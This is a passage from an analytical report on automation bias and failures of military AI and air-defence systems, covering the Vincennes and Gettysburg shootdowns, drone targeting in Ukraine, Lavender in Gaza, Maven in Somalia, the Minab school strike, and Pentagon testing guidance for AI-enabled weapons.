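Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The investigation supports their claim that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft use that mode too. An operator had labelled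 the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" in the system because standing orders required that label for flights leaving Iran.

The F-14 label came from a separate identification friend or foe (IFF) display. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, but the display kept querying the same distance from the ship as the aircraft flew on, so for almost 90 seconds it was set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, code 1100, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put the label on the large screen.

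A check against the airline timetable might have corrected this. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked but didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved a change of time zone and the airliner was late. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

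The crew therefore relied too much on one stray reading and too little on a series of correct ones. The second error resembles disuse, but there is little sign that anyone distrusted the altitude readings. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the readings on his console but didn't check them. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

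### Stress or software design

The investigation attributed the false report of a descent mainly to stress. Captain Will Rogers had under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment around the control room. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The man calling out the descent was convinced that the aircraft was an attacking F-14.

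Ding's *Machine Failing* examines the earlier design of the displays. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued in the mid-1970s for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes read at different times and calculate the change themselves. Jaffe recalled that when RCA sent the Navy its software requirements, the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. Later tests were also too easy. Congress's auditors found that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance.

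The tapes also suggest that the controls were hard to use under pressure. To request a radar beam to guide the missiles, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times before it worked. The officer who had to authorise the request kept pressing keys in the wrong order, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. He was new to the post, so his difficulty is evidence about training as well as design.

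A climb indicator would have directly addressed the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending, especially on the large screens the captain watched, which could not show altitude. It is less clear why people remembered 7,800 feet when their consoles showed over 12,000. Faulty memory explains some of the discrepancy, since the investigators found that one operator's figure matched the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

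Ding also discusses a theory that the Vincennes crew confused the airliner with another aircraft because a track number was reused. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131 to match a report from a nearby frigate, USS Sides. 4474 was later reassigned to a US Navy aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. In this theory, someone on the Vincennes looked up 4474 and read out the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was coming in to land on a carrier.

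The Department of Defense investigators rejected a mix-up of track numbers because the data link never gave one number to two aircraft at once. That doesn't rule out an operator using an old number. Their timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds in the last few minutes before the launch. The other aircraft was then flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that the ship reported for the airliner. But the man who called out the descent remembered noticing that the number had changed, so the theory may explain the wrong speed better than the wrong altitude.

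The crew of the Sides tracked the same airliner. Some of them thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and their captain judged it was no threat. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading towards it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of stress from the effects of the displays.

The two explanations are compatible, because stress makes people misread things and a good display makes misreading harder. Ding is right that the official report never names RCA, so it can't explain why the display lacked such a basic feature. But the reviewers took the design seriously. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF display that follows the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for the words "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier. *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Time's 1988 account of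 the leaked findings, gave a simpler picture.

Nobody can be sure that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report before Crowe did, thought the final report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft had still come from a partly military airfield, was flying toward the ship and was not answering warnings. He noted that an aircraft nine miles away could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

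Fogarty also found that the Navy had designed its tools for identifying hostile aircraft mainly for use in the open ocean. In the Gulf, with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week and an airfield less than 50 miles away, the crew had to do much more of the identification itself. He recommended missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners.

### The Gettysburg fires on returning jets

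In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. It had returned to the area only three days before the shootdown. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew took no part in planning the carrier's air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen on 21 December.

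The crew's two main electronic ways of recognising the returning jets were IFF and Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Both had been malfunctioning for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes showed out-of-date replies or failed to match a reply with the right track. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 also went down completely from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. that evening.

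The Houthis then struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As the jets returned to the carrier, a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its SPY-1 radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Some of the crew believed every friendly jet had already landed.

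Two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were still in the air appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at one of them, which its crew had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile. Both airmen in the jet ejected and survived. Within about a minute the ship fired at the other jet, whose crew watched the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

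The investigators, whose findings the Navy released in December 2025, blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, along with distractions in the control room. The crew overtrusted the equipment by treating the absence of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft, when it mainly showed that the equipment was faulty. This is a different kind of overtrust from following a wrong recommendation.

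Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 friendly jets in the air for every missile, and that missiles never give a friendly reply. If working IFF fails to identify 2% of friendly jets, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50, from 1 to 20 to 2.5 to 1, which makes the track 71% likely to be a missile. If faulty IFF fails to identify half of the friendly jets, a missing reply only doubles the odds, and the chance of a missile is about 9%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will judge the track as if the chance were 71%. If the crew also believes that all its jets have landed, it has almost no harmless explanation left for the track.

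A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on the Gettysburg, and TWZ reports that the service has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A ship with this fault could still have shot down real missiles, because a missile sends no friendly reply for the system to lose, so a long record of successful intercepts would not have exposed the fault.

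U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary of the case, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little training together, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up when they think something is wrong. These points all seem to be true, but the summary does not mention equipment, even though the ship's means of recognising friendly forces had been failing for weeks.

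The investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", although they added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. In 1988, Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently. The findings differ partly because Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had and used, much of which was wrong, while the later investigators judged the decision by all the information available to the captain. By that standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers.

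### Did the Navy limit automation bias better than the Army?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of Aegis and Patriot in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. They argue that the two systems can do much the same things, but that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track. They accept that the Navy's approach does not prevent every accident, and cite the Vincennes as an example.

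The Gettysburg case is a harder test, because the crew's mistake was to trust equipment. Involving several people is a good defence against one operator who accepts whatever the machine shows, but it helps much less when they all share a false belief about whether the machine is working. If nobody tells a new shift about a fault, its members are in that position, however well qualified they are.

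Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence of healthy scepticism, because it warns crews that IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning. But the manual also says that if time is short and the right reply doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew following that advice would doubt the equipment and shoot anyway. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons learned from it rather than the training that Rogers's crew received.

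One accident is not enough to show that the Navy's error rate is as bad as the Army's was. Air Force Times reported that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. If ships had fired once for each attempt, the two wrong shots would be about 1% of engagements, compared with 18% for US Patriot units in 2003. This is only weak evidence that the Navy's rate was lower, because nobody has published the real number of engagements and both percentages depend on how many missiles the enemy launched.

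More recent losses don't yet help with the comparison. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December. Toropin cites no investigation that attributes any of these losses to automation, and the US military was still investigating the loss of the F-16.

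The Navy's policies probably make crews less likely to accept a machine's classification without question, which was a large part of the Army's problem in 2003. But they did not ensure that the people on watch knew which instruments had failed. General scepticism about IFF is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a crew that doubts every missing reply equally will also hesitate to fire at real missiles. The Gettysburg's operators needed a specific warning, at the change of shift, that a friendly jet might appear as unknown that night.

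## What is known about failures of AI targeting and autonomous drones in recent wars?

Much less is public about AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Somalia and Iran than about the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns. Investigators of those shootdowns could question the crews and, in the Vincennes case, study the ship's data. For the recent wars, most of the evidence comes from manufacturers, monitoring groups, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and governments rarely reveal which attacks used AI. It is often clear that a strike killed the wrong people, but not what the software contributed.

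### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to their pilot, and jamming often cuts it as the drone nears its target. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. CSIS reports hit rates of 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need about seven drones per hit without it and about 1.3 with it.

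Air Force Times gives a less favourable figure, reporting that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The two figures probably measure different things, since a drone may hit nearly everything it locks onto but fail to lock onto most targets. Suppose the software can lock onto half of the targets and hits 75% of those, while pilots attack the rest manually and hit 15%. The overall hit rate would be 45%, three times the manual rate but far below the 75% a buyer might expect.

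The Ukrainian drone firms that Air Force Times interviewed said a human always makes the final decision to strike. But once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off an attack on a decoy or a friendly truck. Hit rates don't capture this kind of error because they measure only how often drones reach the chosen target.

The clearest figures on how quickly an enemy can make a weapon less effective come from the American Excalibur artillery shell, a simpler weapon that steers by satellite navigation and uses no machine learning. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur's success rate in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming. If the decline was steady, the rate halved about every 12 days, and a commander who planned with a month-old figure would have expected nearly six times as many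 hits as the shells achieved. Drones that steer by camera avoid this jamming, but netting and decoys can make them less effective too.

Some American drones that had done well at home also struggled in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that drones from Skydio, a Californian company that had won a US Army reconnaissance contract, flew off course or disappeared under Russian jamming. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the Altius, a loitering munition from the American company Anduril, because it crashed and missed its targets. Jamming is a good explanation for Skydio's trouble. The Altius case is harder to interpret, because the drone may have a defect that would also make it crash at home.

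### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender helps identify people as suspected militants. The most detailed and most disputed account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a check of several hundred names had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

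If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target was male would not have caught any of the men marked by mistake.

But there is good reason to doubt that the error rate stayed at 10%. +972's sources said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a looser definition of a militant added police and civil-defence workers. Lavender also relied partly on phone data, and the sources said that people in Gaza constantly changed phones or gave them away during the war. A sample checked early in the war would therefore be a poor guide to Lavender's accuracy months later. The 10% figure applies only to Lavender, so it can't be used to judge Gospel.

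The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early account that reviews lasted only seconds was probably wrong. They cite a later investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

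This dispute affects what kind of failure Lavender represents. If officers approved names because they assumed the machine was right, they showed automation bias. If commanders instead accepted its errors knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, they had judged its accuracy correctly. Better training in how AI fails would help only with the first problem.

Both may have happened, since a commander can approve a system after seeing a sample of its results, and a junior officer can then stop checking because a superior has approved it. In the experiments described earlier, Israeli personnel were averse to AI advice and showed no automation bias, which is some evidence against the claim that officers approved everything. But answering a questionnaire is very different from working through thousands of names in wartime. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected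 one would be much better evidence than either the interviews or the denial.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

"Maven" refers to both Project Maven's image recognition and the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. The system combines detections from the image recognition with other intelligence on one display and helps staff choose targets.

An early case involving Maven's image recognition comes from Syria, where American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in October 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were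 farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software worked as intended by detecting a real vehicle, and people then misidentified the men in it. Maven still contributed, since the men might have driven on unnoticed without it. A detector that finds more vehicles gives its users more chances to misidentify one, so better detection can lead to more wrongful attacks if identification does not improve with it.

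The US military also introduced Maven to Somalia in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars, working with The Intercept, compared alleged American strikes there in the two years before and after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes their analysis. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Increase |
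|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4-fold |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2-fold |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3-fold |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4-fold |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

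The change in harm per strike could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about three times in ten. A few very deadly strikes could also shift the average number of deaths.

A change in the rules may also explain both increases. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner, who investigated the strikes for Amnesty International, told Democracy Now! that the change made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

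The timing makes it especially hard to separate the effect of the new rules from that of Maven. The two years before Maven include about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the two years after it fall entirely under the new ones. It would be better to start the comparison in March 2017, when the new rules took effect, and look for a further change in December, when Maven arrived, though that would leave only nine months of strikes before Maven.

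Airwars' numbers also depend on how it collects them. According to *Back Again* (2023), Airwars' Somalia data combines news reports, American military statements, social media and the work of groups such as Amnesty. It therefore includes strikes and deaths that the military does not acknowledge. In an April 2018 case that Airwars (2018) recorded, US Africa Command denied for a year that it had killed civilians, then admitted it. But if journalists and researchers paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, recorded harm would have risen even if actual harm per strike had not.

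Maven could have contributed by helping the military find more people to attack, as it was meant to do. Its early accuracy is also a concern. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the models may have done better there because they were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's fell below 30% in bad conditions.

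Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the data, and it counters Palantir's claim that the technology helps protect civilians. The data do not show that Maven increased harm, although the article's headline suggests it did. To show that, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon keeps that information classified.

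### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Other counts range from just over 150 to 182.

Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, in April, according to a CNN report carried by the American broadcaster KEYT. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about the findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

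Those accounts agree that the information about the building was out of date. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between it and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

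This is a distribution shift in which the meaning of an input changes. The correct label for the same coordinates changed from "base" to "school", without anyone having to hide or disguise anything. A target recogniser trained on the old labels would have made the same mistake.

Old target lists can accumulate many such errors. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a list change their use each year. After ten years without a check, about 96 in every 1,000 entries would be wrong, compared with at most about ten if someone had checked them all within the past year. Some changes would be harmless, such as a barracks that is now empty, but no one could tell from the list which ones.

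People had several chances to correct the label. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to Bloomberg's account of the findings, as relayed by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

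According to the same article, the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age alone does not explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 should already have shown a school. It seems more likely that reviewers trusted the existing label too much or never looked closely at the pictures.

Maven's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is embedded in the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that the software proposed the school as a target. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that the school was on lists of targets selected before the war.

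The strongest evidence of a problem with Maven comes from investigators who, according to CCTV, found that some Central Command staff had relied on it too much. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

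Central Command needed such help to work as fast as it did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kahn and colleagues write that an Army corps using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour of fresh checking, 2,000 people would have half an hour of work each, but 20 people would have 50 hours each. These staffing figures come from a different unit, so they do not show how many people checked targets in Iran. The workload also doesn't excuse the mistake at Minab, because a building on a list drawn up before the war could have been checked without hurry.

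Early commentary on the Iran school strike mostly defended the AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, grouped the strike with earlier American strikes on the wrong people, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42. An even closer precedent is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US officials attributed to databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

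Those precedents show that the strike on the school could have happened without AI. The later reports about Maven do not change this, but they show that "human error" is an incomplete explanation, because part of the error was a false belief about what the software did. The best-supported cause is an outdated label that several people failed to correct, and the evidence does not justify calling Minab an AI targeting failure.

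The accounts conflict over whether software warned staff about old intelligence, which matters for preventing another such strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources described staff who were waiting for Maven to raise such a warning. Both accounts may be right, since the alerts could have appeared in a different program or to different people. If officials dismissed an alert about the school, a rule that blocked the strike until someone had checked the building might have saved it. If no alert appeared and staff took that as a sign that the data was current, they made an error of omission, and the rule would not have been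 triggered.

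## How are these systems tested before and after they are fielded?

If staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, a trial could have revealed the misunderstanding before the war. Testers would have had to plant a few old records and see whether anyone checked them. Trials with users come late in testing, which begins with choosing the conditions to test and is supposed to continue while the system is in service.

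The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults while they are still building a system, from operational testing, in which troops use it in realistic conditions. In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, one in February on AI-enabled systems (the "AI guidebook" below) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September (the "autonomy guidebook").

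Neither guidebook is binding. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the Department of Defense requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The department's binding rules on operational testing include *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which deals specifically with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires realistic testing of both kinds. Programmes must therefore carry out testing, but they don't have to use any particular method from the guidebooks.

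### Stating the conditions and checking the data

The autonomy guidebook recommends involving testers while planners are still writing the requirements. The requirements should state which decisions the machine will make, what information it needs to make them, how testers will judge them and in what conditions the machine will operate. If Patriot's requirements had stated that a battery would move every few hours, the Army could have checked in 1991 whether batteries were staying in place longer than that.

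Troops also find new uses for weapons. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. People worked out that technique themselves, but an autonomous weapon would need new tests before anyone could rely on it in a new role.

A poorly chosen requirement can also make a system worse. The AI guidebook gives the example of a contractor paid according to how many chemical attacks its detector catches. The contractor will then train the detector with such a heavy penalty for missed attacks that it may raise too many false alarms to be usable. An air-defence contract that rewarded only intercepted missiles would have the same problem, and the false alarms would be friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles.

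The AI guidebook distinguishes verification of training data, which checks whether the data are correct, properly labelled and free from tampering, from validation, which checks whether they suit the mission. Accurately labelled footage of Afghanistan could pass verification but fail validation for a system bound for Ukraine. The guidebook recommends a "data card" for each dataset, recording where the data came from, when and why they were collected, and their known limits. The cards are optional, but under the guidebook's interpretation, a binding instruction on models and simulations requires both verification and validation.

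Vendors may refuse to share data with testers on the grounds that they are proprietary, which leaves testers unable to check them. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends writing information-sharing into contracts, partly so that testers know which parts of a system use AI. Even with such contracts, testers would have no data on how an enemy will behave in a future war.

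### Choosing among too many cases

If testers choose eight factors, such as terrain, weather, target type and jamming, and give each four levels, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Testers who can't try them all may cover every pair, so that each level of each factor appears at least once with each level of every other factor. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 448 to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, so testers need at least 16 tests, and in practice two or three dozen are enough.

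Those 30 tests miss most three-way combinations of conditions. There are 56 ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of levels for each choice, or 3,584 in total. Each test covers 56 of them, so 30 tests cover at most 1,680, or 47%. If a recogniser fails only when snow, low sun and camouflage netting occur together, the tests will probably miss the failure. They also include most pairs only once or twice, so they can easily miss a failure that happens one time in five. They reveal little about factors that nobody listed, such as how long a battery has been running.

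Real systems are affected by far more than eight factors. The autonomy guidebook lists ten for weather alone and estimates that a system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. If each factor has four levels, 15 factors give about a billion combinations and 20 give about a trillion.

Testers can run fewer trials by fitting a curve to the results and using it to predict the cases in between. This works if performance changes smoothly, as it usually does for a physical system such as an aircraft. The AI guidebook warns that a learned model may respond sharply to a tiny change in its input, so curve fitting makes it look more predictable than it is. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for the worst cases.

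In an adaptive search, each result determines the next test. If a recogniser identifies a truck from 2 km but not from 6 km, the next test is at 4 km. Four tests chosen this way narrow the boundary to a 250-metre band, while evenly spaced tests would take 15 to do the same. The autonomy guidebook recommends finding such boundaries in large batches of simulated tests and saving expensive live trials for cases near the boundaries, since a test that the system is sure to pass or fail adds little information.

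Halving the distance works only if there is a single boundary. A learned model can also fail in scattered conditions within a range it otherwise handles well, so a search has to test conditions away from the failures it has already found. A search also doesn't measure how often a system fails in use. It might find 40 failures in 100 runs because it selects conditions likely to cause them, while the rate in ordinary use might be one in 10,000. Estimating that rate requires a separate sample that reflects how often each condition is likely to occur.

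### Why simulated success may not carry over

Searches on this scale are practical only in simulation, which also lets testers try attacks that would be too dangerous to stage. But a simulation can leave out things that matter, a problem engineers call the reality gap. Speeding up the tests can add to the problem, because some autonomy software is built to run in real time and may behave unrealistically when run faster.

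A large number of simulated runs can hide the risk from conditions the simulation leaves out. By the 3/n rule, a million simulated engagements without a failure suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. Suppose that 1% of real engagements involve something missing from the simulation, and that the system fails in 10% of those. The real failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, more than 300 times the limit estimated from the simulation, and another million runs of the same simulation would not reveal it.

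The autonomy guidebook tells testers to repeat selected simulated cases in more realistic tests. If the results disagree, they should correct the simulation and rerun the batch. This catches only errors that the realistic test can reproduce. Neither a simulation nor a live test of a single Patriot battery would have revealed the false tracks that neighbouring radars apparently caused in 2003.

CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give its programmes common, validated simulation tools so that they stop building their own. This should save money and make results easier to compare. But one mistaken assumption about an enemy could then affect the tests of many weapons at once, so some independent simulations are probably worth keeping.

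### Hardware and live forces

Developers next run the software on the computer that the weapon will carry, to check that it makes decisions fast enough. They can then fly it on a substitute aircraft before using the real one. The autonomy guidebook suggests that testers might work up from small, cheap drones to the X-62A, an experimental fighter. Testers can also feed simulated missiles and targets to a real aircraft in flight. Fully live tests on a closed range are more realistic still, but developers rarely have the money or time for many.

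Careful analysis before a flight can find problems that the required safety reviews miss. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory reviews, a team examined how people and software would pass control to each other and what could go wrong at each step. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. In some cases the handover was ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make it safe might have been unsafe. The method depends heavily on the analysts' skill and doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so the count of 50 matters less than the fact that an aircraft could pass its reviews with such problems unresolved.

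### Testing the crew and the machine together

Operational trials should use ordinary crews, since experts may compensate for a confusing display or a weak recogniser. When a human is in the loop, the autonomy guidebook recommends checking that the display helps the operator make an informed decision. When a human is on the loop, it recommends checking whether the system detects and reports anomalies and whether the operator responds effectively. The AI guidebook adds that testers need to know whether the team had valid reasons for its decision, even when the outcome was good. For example, a distracted operator may fail to approve a wrong shot only by chance.

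To measure overtrust, testers should include some events that crews aren't told about in advance. The early Aegis tests used predictable threats, so the Navy learned little from them about how crews would handle an unexpected airliner. Testers should also deliberately introduce system errors, because a good system may make none during a short trial. Most of these errors should occur in conditions where the real system tends to fail, such as heavy jamming.

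The planted errors also have to be as rare as real ones would be on a long, quiet watch, so good trials take many hours. At one planted error per eight-hour watch, testers need 160 hours to collect 20 errors. If the crews catch 14 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

Testers should also count how often the crew overrules the machine when the machine is right. In the invented results below, the machine handles 200 engagements and gets 20 wrong.

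| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that the crew stops, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Correct machine decisions that the crew overrules, out of 180 | 9 | 72 |
| Wrong final decisions, out of 200 | 15 | 74 |

Crew B catches more of the machine's errors but ends up with far more wrong decisions than the 20 the machine would have made alone. Total errors are not a complete measure either, because shooting down an airliner and missing a small drone do not do equal harm. A veto that comes after the missile has hit should count as a failure to catch the error.

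Testers could also run an exercise based on the Gettysburg case, giving the outgoing watch a known equipment fault and seeing whether the incoming watch learns about it.

### Updates, new theatres and daily checks

The autonomy guidebook says that testers often can't finish testing a complex system before it enters service. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. These steps are optional, but Directive 3000.09 requires some retesting of autonomous weapons. After a software change, testers must look for new operating states (modes such as "searching" or "ready to fire") and confirm that critical safety features still work. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

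An update can do harm even when it improves a model's overall score. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and its replacement gets 40 wrong. Of those 40 errors, 25 could be on cases the old model got right. Testers should compare the two models case by case, because crews may have learned where the old one failed and will not expect the new errors.

The directive also requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its "operational environment" that call for more testing. A move to a new theatre should qualify, though someone has to judge how different it is. Changes in crew habits are easier to miss. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews who kept their launchers on standby created a new path between operating states without changing any code.

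Retesting also has to be fast when an enemy keeps adapting. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. The Excalibur shell lost most of its effectiveness in Ukraine within six weeks, so a fix that took two months to test could arrive after the enemy had changed tactics again.

After the loss of the Tornado, a senior RAF commander called for an IFF check after take-off. Such a check would cover only one piece of equipment, but it would test the transponder in use on that flight. The American retesting rules, by contrast, apply only when somebody has noticed a change.

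### Evidence with an expiry date

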